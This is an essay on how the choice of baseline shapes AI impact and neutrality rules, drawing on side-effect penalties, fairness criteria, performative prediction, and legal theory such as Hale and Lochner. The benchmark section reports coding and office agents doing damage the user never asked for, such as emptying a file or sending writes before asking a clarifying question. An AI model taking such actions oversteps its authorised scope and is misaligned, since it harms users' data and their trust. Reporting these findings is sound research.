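# Choosing a baseline for AI impact rules, and whether any system can leave distributions unchanged

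## What an impact rule compares, and why it needs a baseline

An impact rule limits or penalises how far an AI system's effects depart from a baseline, which is some description of "no change". Engineers write such rules for software agents that move files and send email. Regulators and social scientists write them for systems that hand out loans, jobs or public money, and governments and companies write them for chatbots that talk about politics. The baseline may be a past state of the world, an estimate of how things would have gone without the system, or a distribution that somebody judges to be right. A distribution is the pattern in which money, errors, attention or any other outcome falls across people or groups. Two people who measure the same system against different baselines can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

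People write these rules because a system can do its job and still do damage. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 innocent programming tasks and ran two automatic tests on each result, one for the task and one for a particular piece of damage. One task asked for a script that appended one text file to another and could run twice without adding the text twice. The agent did this by emptying the second file, which the user had never asked it to touch. On average the agents, which included GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the damage. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some weaker agent had already gone wrong, so the 37% figure doesn't show how often agents do harm in ordinary work. Still, a check of task success alone would have passed the 58% of runs in which the agent completed the task but did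 the damage.

The emptied file counts as damage only when compared with the file as the user left it. Naiff and Goel (2023) make the general point in *Low-impact agency* that an action has low impact if the world turns out much as it otherwise would have, so judging the action requires a "default world" to compare with the actual one.

### The parts of a rule

Most of the formal work concerns agents, which are systems that take one action after another. A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, and a policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. Researchers usually assume that one available action is a "no-op", which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

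Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form of a side-effect penalty like this. At each step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, which depends on the state s and the action a. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β is the weight the designer gives that deviation. The rule subtracts the weighted deviation from the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain the subtraction with two examples. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but walking round the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the agent avoid it, while the reward for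 the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible change would have ruled out the omelette, however large its reward.

The formula has a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight. A written rule must also specify which outcome it measures, which people or states it covers, and over what period, and these are just as easy to get wrong.

An impact rule depends first on which outcome it measures. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. The system will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of oxygen. Naiff and Goel repeat another example, in which an AI system works out that its actions have very slightly tilted the Earth's balance and will shift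 the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the rule measures displaced mass, killing every human being would count as a trivial impact compared with that shift.

What a rule counts as impact matters as much. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. It counts as collateral damage any write (a change to a record, or a message sent) outside the set that the user authorised, and by that count 15.2% of runs did damage. Reading does not count, so an agent that read somebody's whole inbox to send one authorised reply would be recorded as doing no damage. When a request fits two emails equally well, the authorised set is empty, and any write before a clarifying question is a violation. Models committed that violation in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks, against a damage rate of 8.4% in the rest, so more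 than half of the recorded damage comes from this one decision about what the user had allowed. The paper describes its boundary as an "explicit, auditable default rather than a universally correct boundary", which seems right, since a designer who allowed agents to make a sensible guess would report a much lower damage rate from the same runs.

An impact rule also needs a period over which to compare states. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, a rule that compares states only at the next step won't count the damage. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting both the actual state and the baseline state forward, assuming the agent does nothing more. A very long period is also a problem, because almost any action eventually has vast effects. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger disturbs the weather, which delays a conception by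 seconds, so a different person is born. They would count only effects that someone could have predicted.

The deviation measure determines which departures from the baseline count as worse. If it depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. Some measures penalise only losses, while others penalise every change, including good ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that, under the second kind, an agent that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its work would have a reason not to use it.

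The choice of weight matters because too small a weight makes the penalty ineffective, while too large a weight keeps the agent from acting at all. Designers often start high and lower the weight until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that if the weight is lowered in fixed steps, a single step can turn an idle agent into a harmful one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs, and offers formal guarantees on how often the agent breaks the limit.

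The designer has to pick the baseline separately, because none of these choices determines it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) surveys the side-effects literature and finds that researchers use the baseline as a reference point for measuring and limiting impact, not as a standard of good performance. They judge the agent's performance by other means.

### One allocation, three verdicts

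Suppose a city uses an automated system to award home-repair grants. One district, N, received 20% of last year's grants. This year N has 40% of the applicants and 55% of the homes in greatest need of repair. The system gives N 35% of the grants.

| Baseline | N's share under the baseline | N's actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's grants | 20% | 35% | 15 points up |
| This year's applicants | 40% | 35% | 5 points down |
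| Homes in greatest need | 55% | 35% | 20 points down |

A newspaper could report, with correct arithmetic, either that the city had nearly doubled N's share or that it had given N less than it was due, depending on the baseline. Last year's share is a status-quo baseline, which takes the existing distribution as the zero point. N's share of the neediest homes is a normative baseline, which takes as its zero point a distribution that somebody judges right or owed. N's share of applicants is also normative, though less obviously, because it counts every application as an equal claim and gives no weight to a household with a collapsing roof that never applied.

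Distributional neutrality means leaving a distribution exactly as it is in the chosen baseline, and no allocation in this city is neutral against all three baselines. At 40%, the system would match the applicants but be 20 points above last year and 15 points below need. The result still depends on the baseline if the city only requires the system to stay within ten points of it. An allocation of 35% would then pass against the applicants, but it would be too high against last year and too low against need.

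Once the city builds the baseline into the formula, it also affects what the system does. Suppose one plan gives N 35% and scores 60 on the city's measure of useful repairs, while another gives N 25% and scores 52. The formula subtracts a penalty with a weight of 1 for each percentage point of deviation from the baseline. With last year's grants as the baseline, the first plan nets 60 − 15 = 45 and the second 52 − 5 = 47, so the system chooses the second and N gets 25%. With need as the baseline, the plans net 40 and 22, so the system chooses the first and N gets 35%. If the weight were halved, the system would choose the first plan under last year's baseline too, by 52.5 to 49.5.

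The same deviation can look small or large depending on the measure. N's share of grants is five percentage points below its share of applicants. If 1,000 people apply for 100 grants, 35 of N's 400 applicants succeed (8.75%), compared with 65 of the other 600 (10.8%). An applicant from N is therefore about 19% less likely to get a grant than an applicant from elsewhere.

The same reversal occurs in real allocations. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) studied 3,375 homeless households whom caseworkers had assigned to transitional housing, rapid rehousing or an emergency shelter. They used estimates of each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system for two years under each service. Measured from the worst service for each household, the assignments favoured households without children by 1.3 percentage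 points on average, but measured from the best service, they favoured households with children by 1.6 points.

For any household, the gain over its worst service plus the shortfall from its best service equals the distance between best and worst. That distance averages about 7 points for households without children and 4 for households with them. If caseworkers gave both groups the same average gain over their worst service, the childless households would still average about 3 points further below their best, so no assignment can equalize both measures across the groups. The same is true of any two groups whose average distances differ. The gaps of a point or two in the actual records are estimates from a statistical model and could change with a better model.

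### Three families of rule

For side-effect penalties, "no change" means that an agent's surroundings are as they would be without effects that nobody requested. Researchers have proposed three baselines: the world when the agent was switched on, the world had it never acted, and the world had it skipped only its latest action. Developers also write such rules in plain language. In the October version of its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) writes that the assistant should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", within the agreed scope of a task. The examples include spending money, sending email and deleting files. The passage specifies no baseline, which sometimes matters. If an assistant creates a temporary file and later deletes it, it has changed nothing compared with the start of the task, but it has destroyed a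 file compared with the moment before the deletion. OpenAI has since revised the document, though the main changes listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters.

Fairness criteria apply to systems that make or inform decisions about people. A criterion may require equal rates of approval across groups, or equal rates of error. "No change" then means that the system adds no gap between groups beyond those the criterion accepts as given. In the grant example, a criterion of equal success per application accepts the existing pattern of who applies, while a criterion based on need does not.

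Demands for political neutrality apply mostly to chatbots, and since 2025 US federal orders have required it of models that the government buys. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. "No change" would then mean that the relative standing of the viewpoints is as it was before, or as it ought to be, and those can be very different. In one of their examples, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A chatbot that replies with the current share has stated a fact, but some readers will take the figure as an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish neutrality of aim, which means not intending to favour a side, from neutrality of effect, which means that no side ends up better or worse placed. A developer may achieve the first without the second. Both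 are hard to check, since outsiders cannot fully know a developer's intentions and nobody can trace all the consequences.

### Whether a baseline can be met, and whether it should be the baseline

Whether a system can always comply with a rule and whether complying is safe are largely separate questions. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving serious help with weapons of mass casualty, and Claude can always comply with the whole list by refusing. But Anthropic also warns in the guidance that Claude should never assume an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, because refusing has its own downsides. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, which can match a do-nothing baseline perfectly by doing nothing but will probably crash.

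Fisher and colleagues also take the questions separately, arguing that political neutrality is impossible and that it would not always be desirable. One reason they give for its impossibility is that even taking no position favours the stronger side. Whether it does depends on the baseline. A chatbot that declines to discuss an election leaves the contest roughly as it would be without the chatbot. It favours the stronger side only compared with a contest between equally strong sides, and whether a chatbot should have to make the sides equal is a question about which baseline to use.

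Some baselines are impossible to meet. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that even generating text may use the user's time and money, so an assistant that answers at all cannot have zero side effects, and the rule is to minimise them. In the invented city, holding N to 20% of the grants is feasible, but that doesn't show that last year's distribution was fair. Giving N 55% is feasible if the city has 100 grants for its 1,000 applicants, since 55 of N's 400 applicants can have one. With 800 grants, N's share would be 440, which is 40 more than its number of applicants. The city could still believe N was owed that share, but no system could hand it out unless 40 more people there applied.

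## Checking whether a rule demands the impossible

A rule that requires more grants than there are applicants is clearly impossible to obey. Claims that AI systems can't be neutral are usually much broader, and some are false. Anyone drafting an impact rule needs to know which claims are true, because some rules that sound reasonable can't be obeyed, and developers may call a rule impossible when it is only expensive.

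### One outcome, one baseline

A system can be neutral if a rule specifies one outcome and a single baseline that the system could bring about, so the unqualified claim that "no system can be neutral" is false. For example, the city could match last year's baseline by keeping district N's share of the repair grants at 20%.

A recommender system in New York is a practical example. The city's schools tell applicants how likely they are to get an offer from each high school programme, and "High" means a chance of at least 99%. Recommendations could make those figures wrong, because seats are limited and students steered towards the same programme compete with each other. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that recommended every suitable programme to every eligible student. Acceptance rates fell steeply among students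 whose chance had been "High". They therefore capped the number of recommendations for each programme, using past admissions data to work out how high the caps could be.

In the 2025–26 admissions round, researchers ran a randomised trial with 444 applicants who received recommendations and 822 who didn't. No recipient was rejected by a recommended programme. 16.4% of recipients applied to a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the other applicants applied to one the system would have recommended to them. The researchers had chosen one quantity to protect and, as far as the trial could show, they protected it while deliberately changing another.

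### Two baselines

It is impossible to match two different baselines for the same outcome. Write d(x, b) for the distance between an outcome x and a baseline b. For any two baselines, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, b₁) + d(x, b₂) ≥ d(b₁, b₂)

An award's distances from the two baselines add up to at least the gap between them, so one of the distances must be at least half the gap. In the city, last year's share was 20% and the share based on need is 55%, a gap of 35 points. Every award is therefore at least 17.5 points from one of them. An award of 37.5% is exactly that far from both, and any other award is further from one.

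If a rule allows some tolerance around each baseline, an award can comply only if the tolerances add up to at least the gap between the baselines. A tolerance of 10 points around each gives a total of 20, which is less than the gap, so no award could comply. If the tolerance is 20 points around each, the total is 40, and any award from 35% to 40% would comply.

The argument only works for measures that count deviations in both directions. Suppose the city promises N only that its share won't fall below either last year's share or its share of need. An award of 55% keeps that promise. But the rest of the city had 80% of last year's grants and has 45% of the need, so if the city makes the same promise to them, it has promised 135% of the grants: 55% to N and 80% to the rest. More money would help only if the city promised the rest a number of grants instead of a share. If the city awarded 100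 grants last year and pays for 178 this year, it can give the rest the same 80 and still give N 55%.

The well-known impossibility theorems about fairness also concern several criteria at once, and they leave each criterion achievable by itself.

### No change in anything

Some neutrality rules specify no particular outcome and require the system to change nothing compared with a world where nobody deployed it. A system can obey such a rule only by having no effect at all, not even the one its owner wanted.

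In medicine, a risk model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% risk of a heart attack, 40% go on to have one. Suppose that doctors used to treat none of these patients, and now treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. If the treatment works, the rate in the 40% group might fall to 25%, and the model would no longer be calibrated. The rate would stay at 40% only if the treatment did nothing for them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general result for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In that setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital that required calibration to stay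 unchanged would therefore accept only models that don't improve patients' outcomes.

An impact rule for a useful system therefore needs a list of protected variables that leaves out whatever the system is meant to change, along with some of the side effects of success. More than half of the programmes recommended in New York had more applicants than seats the year before. If a recommendation wins one student a seat at a full programme, another student doesn't get it. No rule could have protected every student's placement and still let the recommendations help anyone into those programmes.

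The list should also specify whether it protects groups or individuals. If N gets 20 grants this year and 20 last year, the city has matched its baseline, even if it passed over every household that would have got a grant under the old system and chose 20 others. The same issue arises in Wisconsin's schools, where the state's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) argue that the state could have used only facts about schools and districts to choose whom to help, and improved the overall graduation rate at least as much. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If that assumption holds, a rule that protected only the statewide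 rate would treat the two methods as equivalent, even though a struggling student in a prosperous district might get help under only one of them.

### Models that change what they predict

The common check of whether a deployed model's predictions still fit the data is a poor test of whether the model changed anything, because the model may have helped to produce the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

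In their framework, θ stands for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution, while here every model has its own. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and Z is a data point. In other words, if a developer deploys the model, collects the data that result and fits a new model to them, the new model is the same as the old one.

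Developers often try to reach a stable model by retraining repeatedly, each time on data produced under the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below one under this condition, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

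If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A developer who keeps retraining will switch between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. No stable model exists, so a rule that required one would be impossible to obey.

When a stable model does exist, it may still have moved the distribution a long way from where it would have been. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin, which is easier to follow as two groups of borrowers. If the bank gives everyone the same score, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay. A model with weight θ predicts a repayment rate of 0.5 + θ for A and 0.5 − θ for B, and its scores push the actual rates in the same direction, to 0.7 + 0.2θ for A and 0.3 − 0.2θ for B. (The size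 of the effect, 0.2, is chosen for illustration.)

| Model | θ | Predicted rate, A | Actual rate, A | Actual rate, B | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Trained on the original data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Lowest error after deployment | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 23% | 53 points |

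The stable model's predictions are exactly right for both groups, and retraining would not change it. Yet the gap between the groups is ten points wider than when everyone had the same score. A stability check can't reveal this. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the check requires only data that the model itself produced, so it makes no comparison with a world without the model.

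The last row may be more worrying. A developer who wants the lowest average error after deployment would choose a model that widens the gap further, because people whose outcomes are nearly certain are easier to predict. A stable model can also have high error. *Performative Prediction* shows that stable models are close to the best available when the effect of predictions is weak enough, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest post-deployment error of any model.

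Whether a demand for stability is impossible to meet can depend on whether it requires a single model. Early work restricted how predictions could affect people, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice". For example, when a doctor treats every patient whose score is above some threshold, a tiny change in the score can cause a sudden jump in outcomes. Without the restrictions, a single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally infeasible to find. But a developer who picks a model at random from a suitable mixture each time can reach a form of stability whenever the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Farina and Perdomo's method does this with far fewer deployments than earlier methods. A stable mixture may still have a large effect on the people it scores.

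### Showing that nothing changed

A system may match its baseline without anyone being able to confirm it, because the baseline is usually what would have happened without the system, and nobody can observe that. Researchers can estimate the baseline and put limits on the likely size of a change, but no finite amount of data will narrow those limits to exactly zero.

Wisconsin ran its early warning system from 2012 to 2023. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of the line for a higher risk category, on the assumption that such students are otherwise similar. Being placed in the higher category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. This is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect above 10%. The result could therefore be good evidence of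 compliance with a rule that allowed changes of up to 15%, but not with one that allowed only 10%. The estimate also concerns students near the line, and is little guide to the effect on those far from it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. If the true effect was small, it's therefore hard to tell whether the help didn't work or the schools never gave it.

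The New York trial's record of no rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds, for a similar reason. About 73 recipants applied to a recommended programme, but about 25 were placed in one. The others were all placed in programmes they had ranked higher, so they never found out whether the recommended one would have accepted them. Even if the true rejection rate were 11%, 25 acceptances in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

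It is easier to show that a system has a large influence than that it has none. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) asked more than 80 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. The researchers used this to estimate what they call performative power, the largest average change that a platform could cause by switching from its current arrangement to any of a set of alternatives. Testing one alternative gives a lower bound on this power, but showing that it is close to zero would require ruling out a large change from every alternative in the set. The baseline here is the status quo, Google's own ranking, which has effects of its own because any ranking has to put some result first.

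Checking that a model stays accurate cannot replace comparing outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with terminal cancer, then decides to give it only to those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner. The model now separates longer-lived from shorter-lived patients even better than before, so a hospital that monitored only this would not notice the harm.

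In their view, the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups' patients do. The hospital has to make this comparison before every doctor uses the model, or keep some doctors without it, so that there is a group to compare with. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a more general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An app's developer could then find the predictions confirmed among existing users and be wrong about everyone else.

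### Rawls, Raz and neutrality by degrees

Philosophers faced much the same problem when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A procedure is neutral if officials can justify it without relying on any disputed view of how to live, for example by appealing to consistency. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect are applied here to what Rawls, in a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, calls a "comprehensive doctrine", a person's overall view of what is right and good. A state could fail at neutrality of effect just because its actions led one doctrine to gain followers, whatever its officials intended.

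In the repair-grant city, officials with no wish to favour anyone could use a neutral procedure, such as a lottery among the applicants, and still change the distribution of grants. N has 40% of the applicants, so it would get about 40% of the grants, twice its share last year.

Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that he did so because educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate and trying to counteract this is futile. They also read Rawls as arguing that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all hold at once. That is trivially true if neutrality of effect is unattainable by itself, but it doesn't show that the other two conflict, and a school system could still be neutral in its procedures and aims.

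Rawls's reason also does not extend to every rule about effects. It concerns the institutions of a whole society and their influence on every doctrine people might hold. A rule that a chatbot must leave all its users' political opinions as they would otherwise have been is about as broad. It faces the same problem, since a chatbot that informs people will change some of their minds and nobody can measure all the changes. A rule about N's share of 100 grants is much narrower, and the city can check it by counting the grants.

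According to Dai and Xiao, Joseph Raz too thought complete neutrality was impossible, because any serious political morality affects how well different ideals of life do. But in 1986 he wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues base their proposals for chatbots on this remark. Dai and Xiao recommend that people who use conflicting standards decide how much inconsistency they will accept.

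Degrees of neutrality make sense with a single baseline. If the baseline is last year's share of 20%, an award of 25% is closer to neutral than one of 35%. With two baselines, degrees make sense only some of the time. Suppose the second baseline is the 55% share based on need. An award of 10% is less neutral than one of 20% because it is further from both baselines. Between 20% and 55%, however, moving closer to one baseline means moving away from the other by the same amount, so nobody can say whether 25% or 45% is more neutral without first deciding how much each baseline matters. The halfway award of 37.5% minimises the larger of the two distances, which is a sensible aim for someone who thinks the baselines matter equally, but someone who thinks only need matters would consider it 17.5 points too low.

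Raz's point helps someone who has already chosen a baseline but can't match it exactly. It also helps rule out options that are worse by every baseline under consideration. It can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about the baseline, and calling a compromise "approximately neutral" hides that somebody had to weigh their claims.

### Why withholding a system isn't automatically neutral

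If the baseline is the world without the system, a developer can guarantee zero deviation by not deploying it. This is true by definition, and it holds for no other baseline. Chiang and colleagues cite evidence that Black, Hispanic and low-income students in New York disproportionately end up at weaker programmes than they could have got into, at no greater distance from home. If the schools had withheld the recommendations, the outcome would have matched the world without the recommender, but those students would have been no closer to a normative baseline in which they get the places open to them.

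Withholding doesn't preserve the present distribution either, because the world keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

The first part responds to the deployed model. The second, Pₜ, makes up a share αₜ of the whole and changes for outside reasons such as the seasons, markets or new policies. A developer who keeps the model fixed prevents only the changes caused by updating it.

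Property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, show how large the outside changes can be. The county values each home every three years, and the owner's tax bill depends on that valuation. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price varied with the price of the home. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another had a ratio about 37% lower, so owners of cheap homes were paying tax at a much higher rate. This gap fell to about 32% before the county revised any valuations, because house prices changed. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

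An official ordered to change nothing would have had to ask what that meant, because keeping the valuations fixed let the tax burden shift relative to what homes were worth, and preventing that shift would have required new valuations. The shift happened to help owners of cheaper homes, but the same inaction would have hurt them if home values had risen faster in expensive neighbourhoods.

The movement also affects how well a later system appears to work. The county's machine-learning model removed about half of the excess burden on cheaper homes in Chicago in 2021, but made no detectable difference to it in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu attributes much of the contrast to the market, which had already corrected part of the problem in the south and then stalled just as the new values took effect. If the county compared the southern suburbs in 2023 with 2017, it would credit the model with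 improvements that came before the model.

Withdrawing a system also differs from never deploying it, because people have come to rely on it. In the earlier example, doctors began treating patients who had a 40% risk of a heart attack, and their rate fell to 25%. The model's predictions for that group are now 15 points too high, so a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might well withdraw it. If the doctors then stopped treating those patients, their rate would return to 40%, and the model's old predictions would be right again.

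## Choosing between the world as it is, the world without the system, and the world as it should be

Most baselines describe the world as it is, the world as it would be without the system, or the world as it should be. In the repair-grant city, district N's 20% share last year is a status-quo baseline, and the 55% share based on need is a normative one. The baseline without the system is the share officials would award N this year if they still chose by hand, which someone would have to estimate. Suppose the estimate is 30%, because many more people in N have applied. The system's award of 35% is then five percentage points more than N would have got without it.

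A rule-writer who uses last year's share as the baseline assumes that last year's distribution needs no justification. If they use the world without the system, they assume that the rule need not address whatever would have happened anyway, including any habit the officials had of overlooking N. If they use need, they assume that somebody can say what N is owed.

There is a good case for each baseline. If the baseline is the world as it is, the city already has last year's figures, and anyone can check them without a statistical model or a theory of justice. People also plan around what they have, and a rule that protects the existing distribution protects those plans.

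The world without the system is the natural baseline for finding out what the system did, and government cost-benefit analysis generally uses a version of it. Richens, Beard and Thompson illustrate its advantage in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) with an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment. The expected return is $100, but the actual return varies widely with the market. The assistant could make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. If its designers penalise variable returns, it will never choose that trade, and if the penalty is large enough it will shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats market losses as its own doing. An assistant that compares each outcome with what would have happened if it had left the investment alone has no reason to do this.

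Only a normative baseline can reveal an injustice that existed before the system and would have continued without it. Such baselines are common in political philosophy. John Locke thought that people could claim land they had worked as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes this condition as a sort of baseline for judging coercive arrangements. It is hard to get people to agree on what counts as enough.

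### The legal argument over the status quo

American lawyers have argued for a century about whether the existing distribution can be a neutral starting point. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) responds to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep the peace, enforce contracts and mostly leave the economy alone. Hale argued that a government that protects property is already intervening, because it forces everyone except the owner to leave the property alone, even if they would use it peacefully.

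Hale considers a worker with no money. Property law forbids the worker to eat other people's food, farm their land or use their machines without permission. Owners will rarely give permission for nothing, so the worker has to take a job with one of them. Workers have some power too, because they can refuse to work, and their wages depend on how much trouble the refusal would cause. Incomes therefore depend partly on powers created by law, and a government that leaves those powers unchanged still affects who gets what.

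Hale did not think this made the existing incomes unjust, and he insisted that calling an arrangement coercive doesn't condemn it. He objected to where people started the accounting. If a streetcar conductor gives one passenger $4.95 and another five cents, it looks like favouritism until we learn that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Hale thought people made the same mistake when they compared only how much tax the rich and the poor paid, and ignored what property law had already given them.

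At the time, the Supreme Court was striking down laws that protected workers. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts the best-known case, *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court voted 5–4 to strike down a limit of 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week for bakery employees. The majority held that the limit violated the freedom to make contracts.

Many critics of the decision object that the judges overrode an elected legislature, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that the main error was the choice of baseline. In his view, the justices thought of markets under the common law (the rules on property and contract that judges had developed over centuries) as part of nature. A law that moved money from employers to workers therefore looked partisan to them, while the rules behind the original incomes didn't look like government action. Strauss (1991),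 in *Sunstein, Statutes, and the Common Law*, quotes a later book in which Sunstein writes that judges saw the common law as "prelegal and neutral". Sunstein later called this general error "status quo neutrality", which means treating respect for existing holdings as neutral and any departure from them as partisan.

Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, argues that Sunstein's account of the history is wrong, although four sitting justices had accepted it by then. Bernstein denies that the Lochner-era Court thought the common law was natural, that it was trying to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, or that it later abandoned *Lochner* because it recognised a mistake about baselines. Amar (2018), in *Against Lochner*, thinks the case was wrongly decided but points out that the same Court accepted many other kinds of limits on contracts. This is hard to reconcile with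 the view that the justices regarded every departure from the common law as suspect.

In *Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein concedes that his 1987 article was not a work of legal history and calls Bernstein's "extremely valuable". But he thinks Bernstein leaves out how the Court understood the "police power", a state's general power to pass laws for the public's health, safety and welfare. The Court held that this power did not cover minimum wages or maximum hours, and Sunstein thinks that limit was closely connected to the common-law baseline. If he is right, the Court could have upheld many laws as proper uses of the police power and still measured the rest against the common law.

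If Bernstein is right on every point, Sunstein loses a historical example, and nobody can cite the fall of *Lochner* as proof that American law has rejected status-quo baselines. But the argument about baselines still holds, because it does not depend on what any judge believed in 1905. Hale had made it without any theory of the justices' motives. Existing holdings depend on legal rules, so a decision to preserve them needs a reason, just as a decision to change them does.

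That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a distribution that needs a defence may well have one. In a passage that Bennett quotes in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Sunstein defends private property on the grounds that secure property gives people stability, encourages them to plan and invest, and makes them less dependent on the whims of officials. Bennett wonders how much of the attack on the status quo is left after this defence, and complains that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a good enough reason for changing it.

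Bennett also sees a practical danger in weighing expectations case by case. Each exception may be reasonable, but together they may destroy the security that protecting property was meant to provide. An impact rule has the same problem if its baseline moves. If the city lets N's share change by up to five points from the previous year's level, the share could rise from 20% to 35% in three years without breaking the rule.

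The weight an expectation deserves depends on who holds it. Hale accepted that someone who had paid full price for a right had a stronger claim to keep it than someone who had paid nothing. But he noticed that the law protected only some expectations. A worker who loses a job, or whose hard-won skill loses its value, may suffer as much as an owner who loses property. The law also can't protect everyone, since keeping up the value of railway shares may mean charging the railway's customers more. In the city, hardly anyone will have planned their life around last year's split of one-off repair grants, so expectations are a weak argument for the status quo there, though they would be a much stronger one for a disability pension.

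### Harm and its baselines

Philosophers who try to define harm also have to choose a baseline. They may count someone as harmed who is worse off than before, worse off than they would otherwise have been, or worse off than they were entitled to be. Richens and colleagues discuss two standard problem cases. In the first, a case of pre-emption, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. In the second, a case of failing to help, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have enjoyed. Richens and colleagues also consider a version in which Alice is a shop clerk who withholds clubs Bob has paid for. The last row of the table adds a case of illness.

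| Case | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? | Worse off than entitled to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have | Yes | No | Yes |
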